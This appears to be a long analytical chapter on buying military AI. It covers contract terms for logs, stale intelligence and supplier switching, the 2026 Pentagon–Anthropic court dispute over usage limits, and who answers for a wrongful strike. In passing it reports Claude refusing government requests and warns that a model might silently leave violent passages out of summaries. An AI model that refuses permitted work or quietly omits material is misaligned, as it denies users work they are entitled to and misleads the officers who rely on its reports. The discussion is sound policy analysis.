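Logs should record the system's inputs, its outputs and the version that produced them, and the force should hold its own copy. If only the supplier holds the logs, investigators of a wrongful strike have to ask for evidence from the company whose product may be at fault. The company may also have deleted the logs on a routine schedule. Keeping a copy takes little storage. A headquarters that saves a five-megabyte image with each of 1,000 recommendations a day needs about 1.8 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.

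Incident reports should go in both directions. If a supplier hears from one army that its model has mistaken a fuel lorry for a launcher, it should warn every other customer using that version. Without this duty, each army may have to discover the error through its own mistaken strike. Armies also have to report errors to the supplier, but may resist doing so to protect secrets. They can usually describe the type of vehicle, the weather and the model version without revealing the place or the operation.

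### A clause on outdated intelligence

The dispute after Minab concerned whose job it was to notice an old record. A contract could answer the question in plain words:

> Beside each proposed target, the software will show the date an analyst last confirmed what is at the site, and the image the analyst used. If the date is missing or more than 90 days old, or if another source connected to the software contradicts the label, the software will mark the target "unconfirmed" and keep it off the strike list. Only an officer named by the commander may remove the mark, and only after checking a recent image. The government will correct its own records. The supplier will test this function before every update and give the commander a list of the sources the function does not check.

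Under this draft, the government remains responsible for the accuracy of its records and the supplier is responsible for the warning. Software without access to the 2019 note about Minab could not have detected the contradiction, but the date of the last confirmation might have helped if the database had recorded it accurately. Staff would have known from the list of unchecked sources that the absence of a warning proved little.

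The clause would create a lot of work. If 600 of 1,000 proposed targets have old dates, and checking each one takes 20 minutes, ten analysts need 20 hours each. That would be hard to manage in the last days before a war but easy over several months. The 90-day limit is also arbitrary. A military runway seldom changes use, so a force could set a longer limit for runways and a shorter one for buildings in towns. The draft requires the image as well as the date because tired staff might confirm old records without looking.

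Staff would know from the clause which checks they have to make themselves, whether or not the supplier has to pay damages if the function fails.

### Changing supplier and getting help in the field

A force depends more on its supplier every year. Staff get used to the supplier's system, the integrator builds more connections to it, and units stop practising the old method. If the supplier then raises its price or neglects a fault, the force has little choice but to accept it. According to GAO, the Pentagon has already had this problem with ordinary weapons, where a lack of data rights reduced readiness and raised maintenance costs.

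The right to leave is useful only if the force can take its data with it. The contract should require the supplier to return images, labels, corrections and logs in a format that other firms can read, and to help with the move. It should also give the force the right to use and share the model's outputs. FEMA could not share the outputs of its damage-assessment software with other federal and state partners because it had not obtained the necessary rights at the start. A similar gap in a military contract could stop a headquarters from telling an ally about a launcher that the model had flagged.

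Even with these rights, a force can't change models quickly. Another firm's model is effectively a new system, and ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials, or 300 days at ten a day. A force that wants an alternative has to keep a second model tested and ready, and pay for both. It could also use an open-weight model, which it can download and run on its own computers. Nobody can then change the version without the force's consent, but there may be no supplier to repair the model or explain what it was trained on.

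The contract should have a separate clause on support in the field. If a system starts flagging hundreds of empty fields at night, a unit can't wait for the supplier's help desk to open. The clause should specify how fast an engineer must respond, whether the supplier's staff will enter a war zone, and how the system will work if its link to the supplier's servers fails. It should also allow engineers to explain what the software checked but bar them from advising on whether to approve a strike.

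### The Pentagon's September 2026 software instruction

*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense), fully adopts the newer way of buying. It tells officials to treat software as "never done". Its preferred route is the software acquisition pathway set out in the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020). Other transaction agreements are one of the default ways to find suppliers. Programmes must obtain enough intellectual property and data rights to operate, maintain and modify the software over the long term.

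For each capability that uses AI, officials must set measurable performance benchmarks, confirm before deployment that the system meets them, and keep monitoring them while it is in use. This could help commanders considerably if the programme office gives them the results. Read literally, the instruction's requirement to record models, versions and datasets covers only programmers' AI tools. But its stated purpose, tracing "AI-driven components", would support a broader reading that includes the model inside a targeting system. A careful programme office should therefore write the broader reading into its contracts.

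The instruction is weaker on some of the clauses a commander needs. It says contracts for software services "should" include data rights, export in open formats, incident reporting and help with leaving the supplier, but that they "will" give the government access to data on how well and how quickly the supplier's teams deliver software. Suppliers must report critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities, but a vulnerability is normally a security weakness that an attacker could use. A model that mistakes fuel lorries for launchers may have no such weakness, so it's doubtful that this rule would require the supplier to report the mistake.

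*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that when the Pentagon uses AI services to write its own software, the supplier must guarantee by contract that it won't use government data or prompts to train outside models. Contracts for targeting systems could also include this guarantee.

### Project Agincourt and the missing guidance

Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's effort to set up a command for autonomous warfare, will try out a purchasing process that connects operators, developers and manufacturers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Vincent reports that the command's approved mission includes "integrating the Joint Force and industry". The project's leaders plan to discuss its purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary laws, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities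 as necessary", according to the leaders' memo. The army, navy and air force will probably still control most of the money, so their contracting officers would still sign most of the contracts.

A direct link would get the commander's complaint about dust to the developer within a day, with the details intact. But it could bypass the people who test changes. Suppose a unit asks for more alerts on Monday, and the developer lowers the alert threshold on Tuesday. The unit would also get more false alarms, and nobody would have measured how many. Operators should be able to request changes, but the contract should allow only the programme office to accept them, after a test. Neither Greenberg Traurig nor Vincent mentions such a term.

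Contracting officers also lack a common guide. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon had issued no department-wide guidance on buying AI, and recommended that it issue some. In August 2026 GAO's website listed this recommendation as partly addressed. GAO's related recommendations to the army, navy and air force remained open, and the services had said they were waiting for the Pentagon to act first. GAO's notes on their progress date from 2025 or earlier, so some work may have advanced since.

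In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to cover data, intellectual property and dependence on one supplier in their AI contracts. But its guidance exempts national security systems, which very probably include targeting software. GAO found in its 2026 report that none of the four agencies it studied, including the Pentagon, systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases. A contracting officer who finds out too late that a clause is missing therefore has no routine way to warn the next one. All four agreed to fix this.

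### British guidance

Britain has clearer rules on the standard a supplier must meet. In a written answer to Parliament, the Ministry of Defence (2025) confirmed that systems bought from outside must meet the same standards as its own under JSP 936, its rules on dependable AI. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, suppliers must demonstrate competence and provide assurance for their products, including evidence of where the data came from. This gives a British programme office a basis for demanding training-data records, though it still has to write the demand into each contract.

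The ministry's practical guidance is less complete. When Burges Salmon reviewed its newer guidance for suppliers, known as AIPH, the sections on law, ethics and governance were still in development. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that recent reforms have made British procurement faster without necessarily dealing with what is unusual about AI. It recommends that the ministry develop enough expertise to judge what it is buying, redesign its contracts and encourage a market of trusted firms that check AI systems. The expertise probably has to come first, because a contractual right to see test reports is of little use to officials who can't understand them.

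Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* (2026) warns that ordinary commercial terms may come under strain as AI suppliers do more defence work, partly because suppliers may want to limit how the armed forces use their models.

### Suppliers' objections

Suppliers worry most about their trade secrets. A developer may have spent years and large sums assembling its training data, and a rival could learn much from a detailed list of sources. The September instruction gives suppliers some reason for concern because, by default, it calls for source code and algorithms to be reusable across the department with unlimited rights, although it deals with ordinary commercial licences separately.

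A commander can oversee a system without owning it. A commander needs error rates, version numbers and logs, none of which would let a competitor copy the model. Government testers can examine the more sensitive records at a secure site under a confidentiality agreement. A neutral third party can also hold a copy of the model and release it to the government only if the supplier goes bankrupt or abandons the product.

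The objection about cost is stronger for some clauses, such as those requiring support for old versions. A supplier that releases a version every ten weeks and supports each one for a year has to keep five or six running at once, and it can reasonably refuse or charge for this. A force can reduce the burden by asking for support only for the version it has approved and the one before. The force will still pay more than an ordinary customer and should budget for this at the start, because a supplier that has absorbed the cost in a low bid will be tempted to neglect the work.

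Small firms have the best case against the clauses. If meeting them costs $500,000 a year, that is 0.5% of a $100 million contract but 25% of a $2 million one. GAO notes that firms new to government work already worry about slow awards, intellectual property and special accounting systems. More paperwork could leave the armed forces with a few large suppliers and make switching harder.

The government can answer much of this objection by matching the clauses to the risk. A program that schedules lorry repairs doesn't need the same contract as one that nominates targets. The government can also publish standard wording, supply the test images and pay for independent checks. An integrator can take over the logs and field support for a small developer, but the developer has to write the list of known failures, because only it has seen them.

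Some in the industry do not treat these terms as a burden. *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), from the British technology trade body techUK, describes procurement as "one of the most consequential control points" in the adoption of AI. The largest developers can still decline a clause they dislike, since a military customer may be a small part of their business. A force has the best chance of getting its terms while several suppliers are competing for the contract. After the award, it may have to wait until the supplier wants a renewal.

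## When the supplier limits how its AI may be used

Most of the clauses a programme office wants limit the supplier, but a supplier's terms can also limit the customer. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, went to court over Anthropic's terms, which ruled out two military uses of its model. A commander whose staff rely on such a model needs to know whether it comes with limits like these, and whether anyone outside the chain of command can enforce them during an operation.

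### The contract and its two limits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the dispute, and the two sides mostly agreed on the facts in it. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon.

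By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for its Pentagon work was looser than its policy for commercial customers. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

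### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed offering Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

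Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each prohibition in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. His main concern about surveillance was that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

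Two episodes added to the distrust. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. Then an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, questioned Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that his company did not object to that use, and Lin noted that Michael had not identified any attempt to stop it.

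Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that the product endangers national security, while invoking the Act implies that national security depends on it. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

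### The supply-chain-risk designation

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. He also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this order had no basis in statute. The war with Iran began on 28 February.

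A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of sensitive systems. Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March under two laws. The next morning, Michael was still negotiating and wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

The justification was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. The company presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that Claude doesn't change once it is installed on the Pentagon's systems and that Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. An update requires installing a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test beforehand. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version before delivering it. That is possible, but the government conceded that it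 is equally possible for any other AI supplier.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
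| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks the government's measures | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin's March injunction covered the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under § 3252. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

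In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the law at issue concerns covert acts, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled the other way in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the case depended largely on the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the law doesn't require a bad motive. He had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to an Associated Press report carried by myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon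 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The court also rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the exclusion resulted from Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

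According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority relied on Anthropic's training of the model, the possibility of updates, and past refusals that the company had since resolved. It did not rely on a remote off switch, because the government had abandoned that claim.

For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but this ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and no decision appears to have followed by early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request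 because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast.

### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If officials have followed Hegseth's January order, contracts signed since then allow any lawful use, but the court rulings don't settle what each supplier promised. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's place. Depending on its design, such a layer could restrict a model more effectively than a written prohibition.

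A company that accepts the clause may still employ people who doubt that its model is ready for every lawful use. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

### The White House's answer

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June, between the first rulings and the final ones. The memorandum, which also ordered a rewrite of the directive on autonomous weapons, does not name Anthropic, but three of its provisions address the problem the dispute raised.

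The White House tells agencies to make sure no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It is unclear whether the approval condition applies to the whole list or only to modifications. If it applies only to modifications, the rule would bar a supplier from having an off switch even with the government's consent.

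Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct that is inconsistent with" the memorandum's policies. The requirement covers subcontractors, so it would apply to a developer whose model is part of an integrator's product. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. The text does not list restrictions on use as grounds for termination. An official could argue that a contractual prohibition is a "capability to prevent use", and the supplier's lawyer could answer that a company with no access to the model has no such capability. A refusal in one negotiation would hardly amount to a repeated pattern.

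The third provision is the least controversial. The memorandum criticises "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and calls for "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". A force with two suppliers can let one keep its limits. If each independently had a 5% chance of withdrawing in a given year, the chance of losing both that year would be 0.25%. But the real chance is probably higher, because a military strike that caused public outrage could turn the staff of both companies against the work at once.

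### A warning, a prohibition and an off switch

Much of the argument treats any limit set by a supplier as a veto. A commander should distinguish between three kinds.

| Kind of limit | Effect on the commander's knowledge | Effect on her authority |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that the model is unreliable for a task | She learns something that testers may have missed | None, because she can still decide to use it |
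| A contractual prohibition on a use | She learns what she may not do, but perhaps not why | Her options narrow, in a way she can plan for |
| A technical ability to stop a use | She may learn of it only when the model fails to respond | The supplier can decide in her place |

Amodei's statement that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare was a warning that would have been useful to the Pentagon even if it had rejected the prohibition. A mandatory "any lawful use" clause can make such information harder to get. A supplier that accepts a use it was free to exclude gives some sign that it thinks its model can cope. If every supplier has to accept every lawful use, a commander can infer nothing from a supplier's signature about what its model does well.

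Because a prohibition needs interpretation, it can become something closer to a veto. Lawyers could disagree for weeks about whether the drones in the earlier example, which search for scattered tanks one by one, are engaged in lethal autonomous warfare. If the contract lets the supplier decide, or requires a phone call to the supplier for an exception, the supplier takes part in the operation. Anthropic said it had never tried to limit the use of its technology in an ad hoc way, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought an operational role beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander can't work with an exception that depends on reaching someone at the company by phone. The parties should agree on borderline examples beforehand, and the government's own lawyers should apply them during operations.

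Developers also build limits into the model itself by training it to refuse some requests. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had refused government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. At least one refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

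A headquarters can cope with refusals it can see. If a model processes 500 intercepts a day and refuses 2% of them, an analyst has to read those ten. It is much more dangerous if the model leaves the violent passages out of a summary and nothing marks the omission. Testers should measure both refusals and omissions on realistic material before fielding, and record them with the model's other error rates.

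### The supplier's argument

Anthropic's case for prohibiting autonomous warfare depends on five steps:

1. A developer knows its model's weaknesses better than its customers do.
2. Anthropic has concluded that Claude is not reliable enough for this use.
3. Mistakes in this use could kill people, and nobody could undo them.
4. A warning might not be enough to prevent the use.
5. The developer may therefore forbid it.

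Anthropic certainly knows more than the Pentagon about how it trained Claude and where earlier versions failed. But it can't see how the Pentagon uses the model, and the Pentagon tests each version itself. The developer is better placed to identify the kinds of errors a model makes, while the military is better placed to judge their consequences in a given operation.

The claim that Claude isn't reliable enough is plausible, since an agent's small errors add up over a long task. But the claim is about the models of early 2026, so a prohibition based on reliability should specify a test result that would end it, such as a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 under agreed conditions. Otherwise, the Pentagon could reasonably suspect that the company would object however good the model became. Anthropic encouraged that suspicion by also saying that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held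 values". That is a moral objection, which a company is entitled to make but test results can't settle.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from a warning to a prohibition, because it depends on the customer ignoring good advice. That can happen when planners are in a hurry, as they were before the Minab strike. But the American directive already requires testing and senior approval for autonomous weapons, so the supplier is not the only safeguard. How much a prohibition adds depends on how well those procedures work.

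The argument also does little to support the ban on mass surveillance. A perfectly reliable model would make such surveillance easier, and Amodei's main objection was that the law had fallen behind. Legislators are better placed than a supplier to update the law, though a supplier may still refuse to take part until they do.

### The government's argument

The Pentagon's case has a similar structure:

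1. The president and the officers under him decide how to use force within the law.
2. They, and not the supplier, answer for the results.
3. They can't plan an operation around equipment that somebody might withhold.
4. A supplier that can forbid a lawful use can withhold its product when it is needed.
5. Suppliers must therefore accept every lawful use.

Anthropic agreed with much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier's power to withhold or change a critical product is a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. That is right, and it would apply equally to a supplier the government liked.

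Officers routinely plan around limits they know about beforehand, which makes such limits different from equipment that stops working without notice. For example, an army doesn't drive a 60-tonne tank over a bridge rated for 40 tonnes, although the law of war permits it. Similarly, a use of a model can be lawful in principle when nobody has shown that the model does it well enough, so "lawful" is a poor description of what the model can do.

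The steps of the argument also support only having at least one dependable product for each lawful task, which the Pentagon can arrange by buying from several companies. The conclusion that every company must sell for every purpose goes further than that. Lin made a related point when she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier but not to impose the wider penalties.

The government has a stronger argument when layers of subcontracts hide the developer from it. An integrator could build a restricted model into a targeting system without telling the programme office, and a commander would then discover the limit during a mission. Requiring every supplier in the chain to disclose such limits would prevent this without banning them.

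The Pentagon also said it wanted neither of the uses Anthropic had prohibited. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it didn't want to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". If so, the prohibition would have restricted it little at the time. But in its April targeting doctrine, the Pentagon reportedly foresees that future war may require completely autonomous systems, so the prohibition could have become a real restriction before the contract ended.

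### When the supplier knows of a defect

Suppose a developer finds that its model, already in use, misses 2% of the missile launches it should report, while analysts working without it miss 5%. A commander under bombardment should keep using the model and assign an extra analyst to the reports. If the developer switched the model off as a precaution, more launches would go unreported.

Suppose the same company finds that another of its models drops the words "not confirmed" from long intelligence summaries, and a headquarters is using those summaries to choose targets in a town. The commander should stop relying on them that day. In both cases she needs the developer's knowledge, as Anthropic's argument implies. But the developer can't see what she is doing, so it doesn't know whether continuing or stopping would save more lives. That favours leaving the decision with her, as the government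 argues.

This works only if developers are willing to report bad news. In his memorandum, Michael cited Anthropic's questions about the use of Claude in an operation as part of the reason for treating the company as a threat. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. A supplier with that fear might not report a defect until it is certain, and a commander could spend weeks acting on bad summaries in the meantime. The government could reduce the risk by stating that a warning about reliability never counts towards a "pattern of conduct" under NSPM-11. A Senate bill on incident reporting by large Pentagon AI suppliers, mentioned in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, might also help, because a company can hardly be blamed for a report the law requires.

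The supplier's case for a prohibition is stronger if officials read the warning and plan to use the model for autonomous attacks anyway. The supplier should then be able to decline to sell the next version for that purpose, but it should not be able to disable the version that units already have, because they may be relying on it for other work.

### When the supplier withdraws during a war

The government's argument is strongest if a company objects to a war and ends its support partway through. How much the force loses depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the company's servers, the company could cut off access immediately. If the force holds its own copy, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, the model keeps working, but nobody at the company repairs faults or helps when the enemy finds a way to deceive the model.

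Anthropic's reasons for its limits don't justify a sudden withdrawal. A model reliable enough to sort intelligence reports doesn't become less reliable because its maker disapproves of the war. The company may refuse to renew the contract, but it should give the military enough notice to test a replacement, and the contract should specify the notice period. If the company stops service without that notice, the Defense Production Act might allow the government to compel it to continue, though even a court order can't ensure that its engineers do their best work.

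In its dispute with Anthropic, the government ended the relationship on the eve of a war, while Anthropic offered to help with the transition. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Claude, but ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in a replacement takes 300 days of field trials. A commander who loses a tested model has to work with a less tested one, whichever side ended the contract.

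## Deciding who is responsible after a wrongful strike

Suppose a commander approves a strike on a vehicle that a model flagged as a missile launcher with a score of 0.94. The vehicle is actually a fuel lorry parked by a café, and the explosion kills six people. Relatives, a prosecutor, the commander's superiors and a judge hearing a claim for damages may all ask who is responsible, but each has to apply a different test.

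| Form of responsibility | Who may have to answer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | Anyone who contributed | The person had some control over the outcome, could have foreseen that kind of harm, and had no good enough reason to risk it |
| Criminal liability for one's own attack | Whoever ordered or carried out the attack | Intent and knowledge (Rome Statute, Article 30) |
| Command responsibility | The commander of people who committed a crime | The commander knew or should have known of the crime and failed to prevent or punish it (Rome Statute, Article 28; Additional Protocol I, Articles 86 and 87) |
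| Military discipline | Any member of the force | In American law, a wilful or negligent failure in a duty the person knew of or should have known of |
| State responsibility | The state whose forces attacked | The conduct counts as the state's own and breaks an international obligation |
| Supplier liability | The company | A defect or carelessness caused the harm, and no legal defence protects the company |

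The Rome Statute is the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). As with Additional Protocol I, the United States hasn't ratified it, so American officers answer mainly to their own military courts.

### A commander's liability for her own attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians. They must not launch the attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, the force must call the attack off. Many states take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time. Waiting an hour for a drone to take another look may be feasible on a quiet day but not when a launcher is about to fire.

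A commander who breaks Article 57 hasn't necessarily committed a crime. The Rome Statute punishes those who intentionally direct attacks at civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 30, a person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". She must also know the relevant facts. A commander who mistakes a fuel lorry for a launcher doesn't intend to attack a civilian object, even if she is careless.

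Courts have disagreed about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough for a conviction. ICC judges have read Article 30 as excluding it. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, applying the protocol in its 2003 *Galić* judgment, accepted it for the crime of attacking civilians. The UN mission's finding that the United States acted recklessly at Minab could therefore support a conviction under the tribunal's standard but not the ICC's. The ICC very probably couldn't hear that case anyway, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court.

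Error rates make the knowledge test harder to apply. If 2% of approved targets are wrong, the chance of at least one wrong strike in 200 is about 98%. A commander can be nearly certain that her campaign will hit someone by mistake, but she knows only that each strike has a 2% risk of being wrong. Criminal courts normally judge the particular attack, so she would not be guilty. This seems right, because a mistaken strike is nearly certain in any long bombing campaign, with or without AI.

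### When the "subordinate" is a machine

A prosecutor who can't prove intent may turn to command responsibility, which has a lower knowledge requirement. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander is liable for crimes by forces under her effective command and control if she knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing or about to commit them. Liability also requires that she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes or refer them for prosecution, and that the crimes resulted from her failure to control her forces properly.

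Article 86 of the protocol has a slightly different knowledge test. The commander must have known of the breach or had information that should have enabled her to conclude that a subordinate was committing one or was going to. Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent, stop and report breaches, ensure that their troops know the rules, and start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate.

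Command responsibility makes a commander answer for somebody else's crime. The launcher model is like a subordinate in that the commander gave it a job and could have found out that it confuses lorries with launchers, but it can't commit a crime because it has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense. Nor can she punish it afterwards. The operator who fired believed that the lorry was a launcher, so he probably committed no crime either. There was therefore probably no crime for the commander to prevent.

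The doctrine of command responsibility still works when a person uses the machine to commit a crime. If an operator knowingly sets a drone to attack every vehicle in a town, and his commander sees the settings and does nothing, Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies just as it would if the operator had used a machine gun.

Lawyers could extend the doctrine of command responsibility by analogy to make commanders liable whenever they should have known that a weapon would hit civilians. That would turn a rule about supervising people into a crime of using weapons carelessly. There is a case for such a crime, but states should write it into law explicitly so that commanders know about it before they act.

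### Discipline and the state's responsibility

Armed forces can discipline their members for carelessness that criminal law does not punish. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a building held by the Taliban. The attack killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but charged nobody with a crime. General Joseph Votel, by then head of Central Command, explained that the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

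An officer can also lose her command without having made the mistake herself. Filler's 2026 chapter on military ethics, *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship collides with another through negligence. The Navy removes her because it made her responsible for building a crew that can sail safely while she sleeps. Removing her protects the next crew, but it doesn't show that she deserves to be punished.

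State responsibility doesn't require proof of what an individual intended. Article 91 of the protocol makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. A government would struggle to avoid responsibility by blaming its software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that a chatbot on its website was responsible for its own statements.

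But a state can still argue that it broke no rule, because Article 57 requires only feasible precautions. If the staff checked the lorry carefully and were still wrong, the state may owe the families nothing under this law.

### The responsibility-gap argument

In the lorry case, then, there may be no crime, no breach of discipline and no violation by the state. Two philosophers have argued that sufficiently autonomous machines create a deeper problem, because nobody would be even morally responsible for some of the harm they cause. Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about learning machines in general:

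1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she could foresee it and had enough control over it.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its data and experience, so neither its maker nor its user can fully predict it.
3. For some of the machine's actions, neither of them therefore has enough control.
4. The machine can't bear responsibility itself.
5. Nobody is responsible for those actions.

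Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), adding the premise that people may fight a war justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths. He argued that no one could do so when a weapon chose its own targets. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they no more control its later choices than parents control their grown-up children. Blaming the commander for the weapon's choice would be unfair, and punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

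The most doubtful step is the inference from unpredictable behaviour to a lack of control. A commander can't predict which lorry the model will get wrong, but she can know that it confuses one make of lorry with launchers and keep the weapon away from roads where that make is common. Blycha and colleagues make the same point about negligence law, which requires a person to foresee the kind of harm but not exactly how it will happen. If people know that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions, the unpredictability of a particular agent is part of the risk its user took on. The paper promotes its own scheme for registering AI agents, but the negligence rule is much older than the scheme.

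Criminal law leaves a gap in responsibility when a prosecutor has to prove intent, because proof of negligence is not enough. The gap is much smaller in morality and civil law. Sparrow was also writing about weapons that would make their own choices in a strong sense, and a model that labels vehicles in drone video is far less autonomous than that.

People already accept that some deaths in war are nobody's fault, for example when a missile's fin snaps because of a defect no inspection could have found. Such deaths don't make all missiles unethical. The argument would be more worrying if AI made these deaths common, or if armed forces found it convenient to describe avoidable errors as unforeseeable.

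### Responsibility for deploying the weapon

The simplest way to assign responsibility is to look at the decision to use the weapon instead of the weapon's choice of target. A driver who sets off with worn brakes can't predict whom he will hit, but he chose to take the risk. A commander who sends a poorly tested drone over a town takes a similar risk.

This reply works only if the commander knew about the risk or could have found out. It also leaves nobody to blame for some deaths, because a commander can take a reasonable risk and be unlucky. That result is less troubling than Sparrow's, because the commander at least weighed the risk and can explain why she accepted it.

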